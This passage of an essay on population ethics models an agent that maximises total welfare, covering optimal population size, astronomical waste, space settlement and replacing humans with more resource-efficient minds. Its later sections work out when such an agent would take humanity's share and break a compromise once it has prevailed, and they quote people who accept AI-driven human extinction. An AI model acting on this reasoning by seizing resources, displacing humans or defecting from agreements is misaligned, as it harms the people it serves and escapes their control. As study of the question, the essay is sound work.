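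Stuart Armstrong, in *Weak repugnant conclusion need not be so repugnant given fixed resources*, makes the logical point more generally. A rule can rank a crowded world Y above a happy world X and still rank some third world, made from the same resources as Y, above both. Armstrong rejects the total view because of the Repugnant Conclusion, and his example instead uses a rule that multiplies average welfare by the logarithm of the population. That rule also implies the Repugnant Conclusion, since the logarithm of a large enough population can make up for any low average. Under this rule, the highest-ranked population in the resource model is about 32 people with about 32 units each.

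Several readers of the logarithm post objected that none of this addresses Parfit's problem, because he was asking what is good, not what is feasible. One added that a moral theory that gives wrong answers to questions we never face probably also gives wrong answers to some that we do. I think they are right that the post doesn't answer the philosophical argument, but their objection doesn't change the prediction of what the agent would do. An agent with a fixed stock of resources picks the best future it can reach, and this need not be one where lives are barely worth living.

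A defender of the total view can also accept the theoretical conclusion. In Spears, Zuber and colleagues' *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion*, 29 philosophers and economists, including Greaves, agree that a satisfactory theory of population need not avoid it.

### What would bring the crowded world back

The agent stops at 368 people because each person needs more than the zero level of resources before their life adds any welfare. If the zero level falls from 1 unit to 0.01, the best population under the logarithmic curve rises a hundredfold, to about 36,800. Each person then gets only 0.027 units, but this is still e times the zero level, so each person's welfare is still 1.

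That reassuring result depends on η. At η = 0.5, the same fall in the zero level also multiplies the best population by a hundred, from 250 to 25,000, but welfare per person falls from 2 to 0.2. If the zero level keeps falling toward nothing, so does welfare per person, and the practical version of the conclusion returns. A zero level that low is hard to imagine for human bodies, though perhaps not for other kinds of mind.

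Welfare that levels off early also pushes people toward the zero level, as the row for η = 4 showed. But on that curve, nobody's welfare can exceed one third, however rich they are, and at 1.59 units people already have one quarter. They have little, but their lives are three quarters as good as any life could be. Whether we should call them barely worth living depends on how good the best possible life is. If even unlimited wealth could only make life slightly better than nothing, the agent would fill the world with lives barely worth living, and so would anyone else who created people at all.

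The stock may also grow with the number of people. New people work, and a population that is too small cannot support printing, medicine or higher education. Greaves therefore adds what a newcomer produces to the comparison, alongside their own welfare and the resources they consume. The loss to everyone else depends on consumption minus production. If each newcomer produces nearly as much as they consume, the others lose almost nothing, and the agent adds people whose own welfare is close to zero.

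A reader of the logarithm post gave a simple formula for this, in which N people produce N + √N units in total, so each has 1 + 1/√N. With c₀ = 1, every person is slightly above the zero level. Total welfare is about 100 for a population of 10,000 and about 1,000 for a population of a million, where each person's welfare is only 0.001. Adding people always increases the total. The example requires that work never becomes much less productive as the population grows, which is unlikely where land or materials are scarce. Another reader suggested that even if machines made everything else, people would still produce friendship for one another, and a good enough friend might be worth more than the resources they use.

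Renström and Spataro study an economy with labour and capital in which welfare is zero at zero consumption. An additive planner always wants the population to grow as fast as physically possible, even though future welfare is discounted. Consumption per head still settles at a steady level, because the model limits how quickly people can have children. They call this the Repugnant Conclusion, but it concerns the population's growth rate and doesn't force individual welfare down to zero. More disturbingly, under their condition for adding a person, a planner may create someone whose life is not worth living if that person produces more than they consume and the gain to others outweighs the harm to them.

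### Fewer people today for the sake of numbers

In *Optimal population and exhaustible resource constraints*, Lawson and Spears study a planner who chooses the size of the population and places some weight on it. They find that a larger weight leads to a smaller population today when the economy depends on a resource that can run out and the discount rate is low enough. In the standard result, a larger weight leads to a larger population and faster growth. In a numerical illustration based on climate change, they find that, with plausible values, the difference matters for both the direction and the size of the best population policy.

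A variant of the resource model, much simpler than theirs, can produce the same reversal. A planner divides 1,000 units between two periods, and technical progress makes each unit go twice as far in the second. The score for each period is N^α × ln c, where α is the weight on numbers. At α = 1, this is the total view, and at α = 0 only welfare per person counts. For a given amount of resources, the best welfare per person is 1/α. The planner chooses how to divide the stock and how many people live in each period:

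| Weight on numbers (α) | Weight of the second period (β) | People in the first period | People in the second period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 45 | 180 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 17 | 539 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 103 | 66 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 246 | 81 |

Without discounting, a planner who cares more about numbers has fewer people in the first period, because the same resources can support many more in the second. With heavy discounting, the usual result returns. In the limit of α = 1 and no discounting, the first period has no people, which the additive agent does not count as a loss as long as the later total is larger.

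### What a new person is worth in money

The total view could recommend more or fewer people than the real world has, depending partly on how much welfare people get from being alive compared with how much they get from consuming more. *Population and Welfare* (Adhami, Bils and colleagues, 2025) uses this comparison to measure economic growth as if each country were trying to increase its total welfare, N × u(c).

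A 1% rise in population raises that total by 1%. A 1% rise in consumption per head raises it by less, because extra consumption has diminishing returns. The economists therefore give population growth a weight v, equal to u(c) divided by c × u′(c), and calculate

**welfare growth = v × population growth + growth of consumption per head**

The result is the rate at which consumption per person would have to grow to raise total welfare by the same amount if the population stayed constant.

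The economists estimate v from the extra pay people demand for taking slightly more dangerous jobs. The United States Environmental Protection Agency uses such evidence to value a life at $7.4 million in 2006 prices, or $185,000 for each of the 40 years that a middle-aged American could still expect to live. Consumption per person, including what the government provides, was $38,000, so v was 185,000/38,000, or 4.87. For other countries and years, the economists assume a logarithmic curve, which makes v larger where people are richer.

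Across 101 countries from 1960 to 2019, consumption per head grew by 2.1% a year on average, and total welfare, measured in this way, by 6.2%. Population growth was only 1.8% a year, but with an average weight of 2.7, it accounted for two thirds of the growth in welfare. The ranking of countries changes a great deal:

| Country | Average v | Growth of consumption per head | Contribution of population | Welfare growth |
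|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 3.4 | 1.8% | 6.8% | 8.6% |
| United States | 4.4 | 2.2% | 4.3% | 6.5% |
| Japan | 3.8 | 3.2% | 1.7% | 4.9% |
| Ethiopia | 0.7 | 2.5% | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| Germany | 4.0 | 2.9% | 0.8% | 3.7% |

Japan did much better than Mexico by the usual measure. Adding up lives instead puts Mexico far ahead, and Japan's growth is slightly negative in the 2010s because its population was shrinking.

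The weight v also measures how far a country is from the best population for a fixed stock. The condition u(c) = c × u′(c) is equivalent to v = 1. A newcomer's welfare is greater than what the others lose by sharing when v is above 1, and smaller when v is below 1. If resources were fixed, the best population for the United States on the total view would therefore be much larger, with each person having much less. Ethiopia is the only country in the table with an average below 1, and by 2019 its figure was nearly 2.

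The curve also implies a zero level, although the economists don't use it this way. Welfare falls to zero at about $292 a year in 2006 prices, so the best share is e times that, or $793. The resources that one American consumed in 2006 would support about 48 people at that level, and their combined welfare would be roughly ten times that of the American. If the value of life were about half as large, so that v was 2.4, the same logarithmic curve would put the zero level near $3,450 and the best share near $9,370. One American's consumption would then support only four people. That version implies that the average life was not worth living in 67 of the 101 countries in 1960, and the economists change the curve's shape to avoid this.

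Adhami and colleagues test their growth figures in similar ways. Their main estimate, weighted by population, is 5.9% a year. Halving the American value of life reduces it to 4.4%, and applying the American weight of 4.87 everywhere raises it to 10.6%. Population is important in every version, but how important is much less certain than the single figure of 6.2% suggests. They decline to say whether birth rates are too low, because their calculation leaves out the pollution people cause and the ideas they contribute.

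Pay for dangerous work reflects what people want in return for a small risk to a life they already have. To get from that to the value of creating someone, the economists assume that a year added by a birth is worth as much as a year added by living longer. *Supplemental Appendix for Population and Welfare* (2025) separates the two for 24 mostly rich countries by holding death rates at their level in the first year of the data. Population growth would then have been 0.53% a year instead of 0.72%, so about a quarter of the actual growth came from longer lives. In Japan, most of it did. Someone who doubts that creating a person is as good as extending a life can accept the part of the growth in welfare that came from longer lives and reject the rest.

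The logarithmic curve is in doubt. In *When GDP Misleads*, Trammell and Jones (2026) infer living standards in the United States from changes in the value people place on their lives. They find that welfare over a lifetime may have risen more than fivefold since 1940, whereas calculations with the usual kind of stable curve suggest it roughly doubled. Their estimate is very sensitive to the interest rate, and a rate four percentage points higher would turn the rise into a fall of more than half. If welfare at a given level of consumption changes over time, as the larger estimate suggests, no single curve can determine how many people the agent should want.

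## When would it spend the resources within its reach?

Once the agent can choose the population, it can fill some periods with people and leave others empty, instead of sharing a fixed stock among a fixed number of periods. In the resource model with logarithmic welfare, the best share is still about 2.72 units per person per period, so if a period is a year, a stock of 1,000 units supports 368 years of life. The agent could have 368 people alive for one year, about 37 people for ten years, or one person for 368 years. These plans all have the same total utility, so an agent that doesn't discount is indifferent between them, as long as the stock doesn't decay.

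This also removes the difficulty with Gale's cake, where every plan was worse than some more even one. Spreading the stock more thinly stops raising total utility once a year of life gets less than 2.72 units, so even an endless future has a best plan, and countless others are equally good.

More units in a given year mean more people at the same standard of living, so the value of a year's consumption rises in proportion to the units spent on it. The agent therefore has no reason to spread its spending beyond the year in which a unit adds the most value. Any pure discount rate, however small, breaks the tie and leads the agent to use up the whole stock at once, whereas with a fixed number of people it would still spread the stock over many periods.

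### What breaks the tie

Keeping a unit for another year is worthwhile if

**improvement > loss + risk + δ**

Improvement is the yearly rate at which better technology lets a unit of resources support more life. Loss is the yearly rate at which the stock shrinks as stars burn out or galaxies drift beyond reach. Risk is the yearly probability of losing the whole stock to war, theft or extinction, and δ is the pure discount rate, which is zero for this agent. Suppose technology improves by 2% a year, while the stock shrinks by 0.5% and faces a 1% risk. Waiting a century then raises the expected total by about 65%. The agent keeps waiting until improvement slows to 1.5% a year, and then spends everything.

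Fixed resource requirements can favor spending either quickly or slowly. If each inhabited year uses 10 units, whatever the population, the agent does best to have everyone live in a single year. If instead it must use 5 units to build a home for each person, and the homes last, it prefers a few people over a long time. The table gives the highest total welfare that 1,000 units can produce in each case.

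| Years in use | No fixed cost | 10 units for each inhabited year | 5 units for each home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 368 | 364 | 163 |
| 10 | 368 | 331 | 314 |
| 50 | 368 | 184 | 355 |

### The price of delay

Stars use up their energy whether or not anyone captures it. In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) estimated how many lives humanity forgoes with each second that it delays settling space. He assumes the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. He supposes that, with advanced technology, each star's energy could power 10⁴² computer operations a second, and that simulating a human brain would take at most about 10¹⁷ operations a second. That gives 10²⁵ simulated people per star and 10³⁸ in the supercluster. If we count a century as one lifetime, a century's delay forgoes 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ a second. Bostrom also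 considers people with biological bodies. If 10¹⁰ of them lived around each star, a second's delay would still forgo more than 10¹³ lives.

On these numbers, bringing settlement forward by one second would add more to total utility than almost anything else a person could do. But Bostrom argues that a total utilitarian should put safety before speed, because a civilisation that destroys itself loses all the utility it would have produced later.

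We can redo his comparison. Let p be the probability that settlement ever happens, and T the number of years for which the resources would last at a constant rate of use. If settlement starts D years late, the expected number of years of use is p × (T − D). Raising the probability by Δp therefore makes up for a delay of

**D = T × Δp / (p + Δp)**

If T is a billion years, raising p from 99% to 100% justifies a delay of 10 million years, and raising it from 50% to 51% justifies almost 20 million. Bostrom puts the figure for a single percentage point at "over 10 million" years, since galaxies last for billions of years. A ten-year delay is worthwhile if it raises the probability of success by one in a hundred million.

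The answer depends on T, the time the resources would last. If they would last only 10,000 years, the same percentage point is worth a delay of about a century. The calculation also assumes that waiting is safe. If each year before settlement carries a one-in-10,000 risk of extinction, a century of waiting adds about one percentage point of risk, which cancels the gain. Safety still comes first in that case, but the agent has to include the risk of waiting when it works out which option is safest.

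Bostrom's ranking depends on counting people who might never exist. He contrasts the total utilitarian with someone who has obligations only to people who exist now or will come to exist, and who does not count the loss of potential lives as a reason extinction is bad. Speed matters much more to her. People alive now might benefit enormously from settling space if medicine could keep them alive long enough, so she must weigh the risk that they die of old age against the risk that a catastrophe kills everyone.

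Bostrom used "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from delayed expansion, but writers now often use it for the loss from failed or flawed expansion, as the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* entry notes.

### Waiting for the cold

The universe itself might make resources go further with time. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, start from Landauer's limit, the least energy that a computer must give off as heat when it erases one bit of information:

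**E = k × T × ln 2**

Here k is a constant of nature and T now stands for the temperature of the surroundings. At half the temperature, the same energy is enough for twice as many erasures. A computer can do much of its work reversibly, without erasing anything, but it cannot keep correcting errors forever without erasing something.

The temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang is now about 3 kelvin, or 3 degrees above absolute zero, and falls exponentially as the universe expands. After about 1.4 trillion years, surroundings will reach their minimum temperature of roughly 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. On this argument, a civilisation that stored its energy until then could do 10³⁰ times as much computing. The Earth's mass alone would then power more computation than the whole observable universe would today. Sandberg and colleagues use this to explain why we see no aliens. Older civilisations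 may have claimed territory and then gone dormant until the universe is cold enough.

The temperature floor gives the agent a reason to stop waiting. If the universe kept cooling at the same rate forever and nothing wore out, the agent would always put off spending its resources, as it did with fast-growing savings.

Waiting this long takes extraordinary patience. Spread over 1.4 trillion years, a 10³⁰-fold gain is growth of about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ a year. An annual discount rate of five billionths of one per cent, or a yearly risk of one in 20 billion of losing the stock, would cancel it. Sandberg and colleagues expect a mature civilisation to have reduced its risks to a minimum. They add that it could switch itself off in the meantime, so nobody would experience the wait. A dormant civilisation could still lose its resources to accident or theft.

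The figure of 10³⁰ is also an upper limit. At around 10⁻⁸ kelvin, which the universe will reach in about 270 billion years, errors begin to depend more on quantum effects than on heat. The design that Sandberg and colleagues regard as more realistic operates at that temperature. The energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to temperature, so this design could perform about 300 million times as many erasures as a computer at 3 kelvin using the same energy.

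Even this smaller gain may not exist for the resources that exist today. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) argue in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* that erasure fundamentally uses up negentropy, which is the gap between how disordered something is and how disordered it could become. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error at any temperature.

An engine that runs on heat flowing from a hotter body to a colder one can drive a machine that erases bits, moving disorder from the computer's memory into the colder body. This can continue until both bodies are at the same temperature. The total number of erasures depends on how far the two bodies were from equilibrium at the start. The process doesn't involve the background radiation, so neither the radiation's temperature nor the timing of the erasures changes this total.

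Sandberg and colleagues knew that other kinds of ordered reservoir could be used to erase information, but thought that making one would take work unless a civilisation found one untapped. Bennett and colleagues reply that the universe is full of matter out of equilibrium with other matter, and that all of it can absorb disorder. This seems decisive against waiting now, because it replaces an assumption about where waste heat has to go with ordinary thermodynamics. Sandberg confirmed that the critics had summarised his argument fairly.

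Waiting can still pay much later. Suppose a civilisation has gathered all the matter it can reach and brought it to one temperature T_R, so that the only difference left to exploit is with the colder sky at temperature T. Then

**erasures are proportional to T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T)**

If the matter is at 10 kelvin and the sky cools slowly from 5 to 0.1 kelvin, a civilisation that exploits the temperature difference immediately and then keeps pace with the cooling gets about 0.3 on this scale, while one that waits until the end gets about 94. But the civilisation can put this stage off by trapping some of the radiation in an insulated container and using it as a second body. Building the container takes matter, so even cold, inert matter becomes worth controlling. Bennett and colleagues caution that their model leaves out much of the physics of an expanding universe, which might overturn both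 sides' conclusions.

For the additive agent, the rebuttal makes early and late consumption equally good again, but the pace of consumption still matters. A physical computer loses energy to something like friction at every step. Slower steps waste less, although running slowly leaves more time for errors. If negentropy is the agent's limiting resource, there is a best speed, which may be far slower than the hardware allows.

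### Secure early, consume late

Claiming a resource and consuming it are separate acts, and both papers give the agent reasons to claim early. Sandberg and colleagues expect a civilisation to expand first and then wait. Bennett and colleagues find no reason to wait, but an additional reason to take control of matter. The expansion of the universe makes delay costly because it carries distant galaxies out of reach. Sandberg and colleagues estimate how much a civilisation could obtain at different travelling speeds:

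| Extent of settlement | Total mass (kg) | Stars and planets (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| One supercluster | 3.3 × 10⁴⁷ | 2.7 × 10⁴⁵ |
| Travel at 50% of the speed of light | 6.3 × 10⁵⁰ | 5.2 × 10⁴⁸ |
| Travel at 80% | 4.2 × 10⁵¹ | 3.5 × 10⁴⁹ |
| Travel at 99% | 2.3 × 10⁵² | 1.9 × 10⁵⁰ |

About 85% of the matter within reach is dark matter, which may or may not be usable. Within roughly 100 billion years, the expansion of the universe will cut galaxy clusters off from one another. Anyone who values knowledge shared across a whole civilisation gains little from settlements that can never communicate. But an additive agent counts the welfare in a cut-off galaxy in full, so it wants the distant galaxies as well.

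The physical need to hurry is easy to exaggerate. A star like the Sun turns only about 0.07% of its mass into energy over its life. A civilisation that could convert matter into energy would lose very little by leaving the stars alight, whereas one that lived on starlight would lose energy at the rate in Bostrom's calculation. Even that civilisation would lose only one ten-millionth of a billion-year future by starting a century late.

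A rival is far more dangerous, because it could take everything in that century. The agent would therefore put much of its early effort into safety, probes and defence, and leave most consumption for later. How much people alive now would give up for this is the saving problem again. Taking resources they already own raises the separate question of control.

### Is twice as much worth twice as much?

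How hard an agent competes for distant galaxies depends on whether value keeps rising with resources. In the resource model it does, because doubling the stock of resources doubles the best population. *No Easy Eutopia*, by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill (Forethought, 2025), calls this a linear view and estimates that humanity could affect 20 billion galaxies. On a linear view, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value.

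Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a ceiling on value often would not remove the desire for more galaxies. If the ceiling applies to the universe as a whole, and the universe contains vast numbers of other civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly. Over such a small range, a smooth curve relating value to resources is almost a straight line, so the value humanity adds is still nearly proportional to the resources it uses. A low ceiling on humanity's own contribution could make the agent content with less, but Moorhouse and MacAskill find such ceilings hard to defend.

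They also argue that a linear view requires particular uses of resources, because the best uses probably produce far more value per unit of resources than almost any others. In the resource model, by contrast, any standard of living between about 1.3 and 14.5 units per person gives at least half of the maximum total. But the model contains only one kind of person, while their argument depends on some experiences being far more valuable than others that use the same resources. They list using resources quickly when slower use would be more efficient among the possible moral mistakes.

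Bostrom's priority on survival needs qualifying if a surviving civilisation could waste most of its potential in such ways. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) gives an example in which civilisation has an 80% chance of surviving and, if it does, achieves 10% of the best feasible value. Eliminating the risk to survival would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best feasible value. Making the surviving future as good as possible would add 80% × 90%, or 72%. Raising its quality from 10% to 12.5% would add as much as removing all the risk. MacAskill concedes that quality is probably harder to improve, and concludes only that the two aims have similar priority.

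### Rules for claiming space

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *One Small Step Memo* (2023), multilateral agreements do not address whether private operators can claim territory on celestial bodies or own what they extract. *Is space a Global Common* (Martinez and Johnson, 2026) describes declining international support for the older idea that space is a commons.

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill thinks the likely default is "seizers keepers", where whoever reaches resources in space first keeps them indefinitely. This could matter long before anyone leaves the solar system. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country or company that captured much of it could outgrow all the others without a war. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* doubts that space would add much, because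 growth on Earth alone may give one competitor a decisive lead.

MacAskill would prefer to delay large claims in space. Restrictions could be explicitly temporary, or apply only once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. A treaty could also allow travel beyond the solar system only with international agreement. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* also says that a rush to settle space could make later agreement much harder, but adds that a serious delay may need more cooperation than governments and companies can manage.

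An additive agent with a horizon of a billion years would calculate that a 20-year moratorium loses two parts in a hundred million of the total utility, which a very small reduction in the risk of war would make up for. A permanent ban would lose nearly all of that utility. An agent that expected others to break the moratorium would have a strong reason to break it first, so the rule needs enforcement.

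Enforcement is difficult over interstellar distances because a settlement could cheat its trading partners for millions of years before the news reached them. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) discusses sending an AI monitor with every probe. The proposal draws on AI 2040, a scenario about the arrival of advanced AI. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* (2026) objects to another part of that scenario, in which today's distribution of wealth turns into permanent ownership of galaxies. *On owning galaxies* doubts that such ownership would last, because a far more capable AI could find a legal way to get people to sign their property away.

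The additive agent has its own objection to permanent ownership, which is that owners may support fewer good lives than their resources allow. In the resource model, an owner who keeps 1,000 units for herself has a welfare of 6.9, while the same units could support 368 people with a total welfare of 368. The agent would object even to an equal division of galaxies if the owners left them empty, but it would accept almost any division if the owners used them to support as many good lives as possible.

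## Would it replace human beings with minds that need fewer resources?

The agent wants its resources to produce as much welfare as possible, and nothing in its utility function says that the welfare must be human. So far, everyone in the resource model has had the same zero level and the same welfare curve. Suppose instead that there are several kinds of mind, and that a mind of a given kind has a welfare of a × ln(c/c₀), where a and c₀ differ from kind to kind. The best share for each kind is again e times its own zero level. If the agent spends the whole stock R on one kind, it gets

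**largest total = R × a / (e × c₀)**

so a/(e × c₀) is the most welfare that one unit of resources can produce in that kind of mind.

For human beings, with a = 1 and c₀ = 1, the yield is 0.37 per unit. A mind that feels everything a tenth as strongly (a = 0.1) but has a zero level of only 0.001 would have a yield of 37. With 1,000 units, the agent can support 368 humans with a welfare of 1 each, or 368,000 of the other minds with a welfare of 0.1 each, and the second total is a hundred times the first. A mixture would produce less welfare than the second option, because each unit used for humans would produce a hundred times as much welfare if used for the other minds. An agent that maximises the sum therefore looks for whatever produces the most welfare per unit of resources and uses all its resources on that.

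### Which species is most efficient?

In *Totalism, Animals, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, O'Brien (2024) calls this rate the "Efficiency of Welfare Production" and compares humans with mice. A person eats about 1.8 kg of food a day and a mouse about 3 grams, so one person's food would feed 600 mice. Even if a person enjoys a meal a hundred times as much as a mouse does, the food produces six times as much pleasure when mice eat it.

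For welfare in general, O'Brien assumes that a mouse's feelings are up to a quarter as intense as a human's. He bases this on work by Rethink Priorities, which estimated the gap between the best and worst states an animal can feel at slightly over half the human gap for pigs and a third for chickens. At a quarter, a given amount of food would support 150 times as much welfare in mice as in humans. This figure doesn't change because a mouse lives for two years and a person for 80, since forty mice living one after another eat no more than one mouse living for 80 years would.

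The figure of a quarter is a guess about how good a mouse's life can be at its best moments, and life in a crowded colony may be much worse. Housing and care also take resources. But the conclusion holds even with large errors. If food were the only resource needed, humans would be more efficient only if a mouse's welfare at any moment were less than one 600th of a person's.

O'Brien takes seriously the possibility that music, philosophy and the other pleasures that only humans have are worth so much that no feasible number of mice could match them. The best world would then contain as many people as could enjoy such things, and the planner would pave over the wilderness to make room for them. Whichever species it favored, the planner would treat the others as a waste of resources.

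This brings back the practical version of the Repugnant Conclusion, which had been avoided because a human life takes so many resources. People already farm animals in enormous numbers, including between 250 and 600 billion crustaceans in 2017, although many farmed animals may have lives not worth living. Breeding small animals is also far easier to control than human reproduction. O'Brien thinks that if the total view gives us a reason to move towards a world of mice, that counts against the total view.

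### From the utility monster to digital minds

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a being that gains more welfare from any sacrifice than other people lose by making it. He objected that utilitarianism seems to require that we all "be sacrificed in the monster's maw". Derek Parfit answered that we can hardly imagine one life millions of times as good as the best human life, but that a large enough number of lives gives the same result. The example of the 368,000 minds also relies on numbers, since each mind has less welfare than a human being would have.

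Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that artificial minds could be utility monsters in several ways at once. They call a being that is superhumanly efficient at getting welfare from resources a "super-beneficiary". Their main examples are minds that cost less to run than humans, exist in larger numbers, think faster or have more intense experiences.

The agent's choice depends most directly on the resources each mind needs. A digital mind needs computer hardware and electricity but no food, housing, transport or medicine, and virtual goods are cheaper than physical ones. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which would provide 120 times as much life for the same energy.

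The number of digital minds could grow quickly because anyone with spare hardware can copy software. A population increase that takes humans centuries might take digital minds a small part of one human lifetime. Copies also don't need the years of expensive upbringing that humans do, since they are adults from the start.

Digital minds could also run fast. Computer chips switch millions of times as often as human neurons fire, so a digital mind like ours might live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. But a faster mind needs more hardware, and Shulman and Bostrom expect the resources required to rise roughly in proportion to speed at first and more steeply later. For the additive agent, one mind at a thousand times normal speed is then worth no more than a thousand minds at normal speed. Slow minds may even be better, since they waste less energy. Speed matters more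 to someone who wants to benefit existing individuals, because speeding up a digital mind can give it many extra years of experience.

The argument about intensity starts from evolution. An animal that stays in a fire for a few moments can lose its whole reproductive future, but no single meal or mating can add nearly as much to it. Natural selection would therefore tend to make the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures, and to limit pleasure through hunger, boredom and tolerance. An engineer could leave out those limits and make pleasures as intense as the worst pains are now.

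Other routes depend on what welfare is. If it consists in getting what one wants, a designer could build minds with desires that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a desire that at least fourteen stars exist. The size of the minds may matter too. If welfare rises more slowly than resource use as minds get larger, the best use of resources is a vast number of tiny minds, and if it rises faster, a few giant ones. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a coincidence if human size were best. O'Brien expects that digital copies of simple animal brains would need fewer resources to run than digital humans and would therefore be the better use of resources.

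### Objections to the efficiency claim

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the EA Forum, first objects that Shulman and Bostrom confuse number with efficiency. A billion digital minds may have more total welfare than a million people, but this doesn't show that they produce more welfare per unit of resources. The objection is correct, so the growth of the digital population isn't a reason to think digital minds use resources more efficiently, except that they don't need the resources people use in childhood.

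The post's author complains that Shulman and Bostrom call cheap digital life "plausible" without citing evidence beyond the falling price of computers. He or she also suspects that every conscious mind may have the same maximum intensity of experience. A reader replied that one could copy a human brain digitally and then make a series of changes that each intensify its experiences. This seems a good reply if such a copy would be conscious, though the reader doubted that anyone could say how much the intensity had risen.

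A mind that never tires of a pleasure might repeat it forever and do nothing else. That is no problem if welfare is only pleasure, but if a good life needs a balance of friendship, knowledge and achievement, such a mind might have a worse life than a human being.

A more basic doubt is whether digital minds have any welfare. Shulman and Bostrom assume that a suitably designed one could be conscious, but some philosophers think consciousness requires biological neurons. Shulman and Bostrom's principle of "substrate non-discrimination" gives equal moral status to two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience, whatever they are made of. It doesn't settle the doubt, because it doesn't apply to a machine with no experience.

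Suppose digital minds, if they have any welfare, would produce k times as much of it per unit of resources as humans do, and let p be the probability that they have any. Their expected yield is then p × k times the human yield, so the additive agent prefers them to humans whenever p is above 1/k. At k = 1,000, a probability of 1% is enough, although there would then be a 99% chance that the agent had replaced everyone with machines that feel nothing. The agent would investigate first, because a delay would use up so little of a long future, but if the doubt never went away, it would take the gamble.

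### The price of a small human share

Replacement might seem unnecessary in a universe with room for everyone. Suppose humans hold a fraction f of the stock R and produce 1 unit of welfare from each unit of resources, while other minds produce k. If the humans keep their share, the total is fR + (1 − f)kR. If the other minds get everything, it is kR. The difference is

**cost of leaving humans their share = f(k − 1)R**

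The table uses a stock of a billion units and k = 1,000, so the largest possible total is a trillion.

| Human share | Welfare of the humans | Cost to the total | Cost as a proportion of the largest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1 billion | 999 billion | 99.9% |
| 1% | 10 million | 9.99 billion | 1% |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | 99.9 million | 0.01% |
| One millionth | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.0001% |

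In the last row, the loss is proportionally so small that a person would probably ignore it. The agent compares totals, so it still chooses the one that is larger by 999,000. It makes the same choice for any f above zero, as long as k is above 1.

The agent also doesn't become more willing to leave resources to humans as it gains more of them. If humans need a fixed amount H, leaving it to them lowers total utility by H(k − 1), whether the agent controls one planet or a billion galaxies.

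But taking the share might be dangerous. Suppose the attempt carries a probability q of losing everything, for example in a war. The agent then goes ahead only if q is below f(k − 1)/k, which is almost f. A one-in-a-million chance of disaster is therefore enough to protect a share of one millionth. Humans would be safe as long as they, or someone who cared about them, could create that much risk for the agent.

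### Rules that would leave the share alone

Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, looks for a way of valuing welfare that would keep humanity in existence. In his example, the resources that support one happy human could support ten artificial minds with a hundred times as much welfare each. Replacing humans one at a time raises both total and average welfare at every step, so even the average view, which would reject O'Brien's mice, accepts these minds. Giving extra weight to the worse off doesn't prevent the replacement either, because ten very happy lives still count for more than one moderately happy life.

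Hong therefore applies diminishing value to groups instead of individuals. He adds the square root of total human welfare to the square root of total artificial welfare, so each extra unit of welfare counts for less in the group that already has more. The sum is highest when humans get 1/(1 + k) of the resources, which is about 0.1% at k = 1,000. With logarithms instead of square roots, each group gets half, however large k is.

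The result depends on how the groups are chosen. If everyone belongs to a single group, Hong's rule becomes the total view, and if each individual is a separate group, it becomes the weighting that failed before. Hong replies that we must choose the groups partly by asking which distributions seem better. That is a reasonable way to do ethics, but it means the rule cannot give an independent reason to think humans should keep a share.

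A side constraint forbids certain acts, such as taking what belongs to others, however much they would add to the total. An agent with this constraint would leave the humans their property even at k = 1,000,000. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that property is only part of the problem. If a state pays an equal basic income to everyone, including digital minds, the payment falls as those minds multiply, until it no longer keeps a human being alive. In a democracy, digital minds would also soon outvote us. The forum post's answer is that a fair state can pay more to those who need more, as states already do with disability benefits. That would justify a larger payment for each human, but it wouldn't limit how many digital minds could claim the income.

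Shulman and Bostrom prefer a compromise. They compare three policies: giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to super-beneficiaries, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%. The third is about 99.99% as good as the second on the total view. They suggest it may be at least 90% as good for humans as the first, because artificial minds would make the world so rich.

The forum post objects that the 90% figure is unexplained. In the resource model, whether a person would keep 90% of her welfare with a ten-thousandth of the resources depends on η. On the logarithmic curve (η = 1), that cut always lowers her welfare by 9.2 units, which is a tenth of her welfare only if her resources would otherwise have been 10⁴⁰ times the zero level. At η = 2, about 100,000 times the zero level is enough. The claim is therefore easy to believe if human welfare levels off, but much harder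 to believe if it keeps rising with the logarithm of wealth.

A compromise of this kind is attractive before anyone knows who will prevail. If one side would otherwise take everything, the additive agent does better with a compromise worth 99.99% as much to it as taking everything, unless it is more than 99.99% sure of winning. Humans who value the compromise at 90% of taking everything should accept it unless they are more than 90% sure of winning. Once the agent has won, though, breaking the agreement raises the total. Shulman and Bostrom regard this as the greater challenge. They suggest, among other things, creating a large majority of digital minds that want to keep the agreement, and they discuss whether it would be wrong to design a mind's wishes for that purpose.

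### Who would accept replacement?

Some people would accept the replacement of humans under certain conditions. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a polemical guest essay, quotes the computer scientist Rich Sutton on the possibility of AI causing human extinction. If humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, Sutton said, "I think it would be OK." The essay groups him with people who value intelligence and complexity, rather than with utilitarians. It also cites the Berkeley researcher Andrew Critch, who estimates, from his own impression rather than a survey, that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they believe AI would be morally superior.

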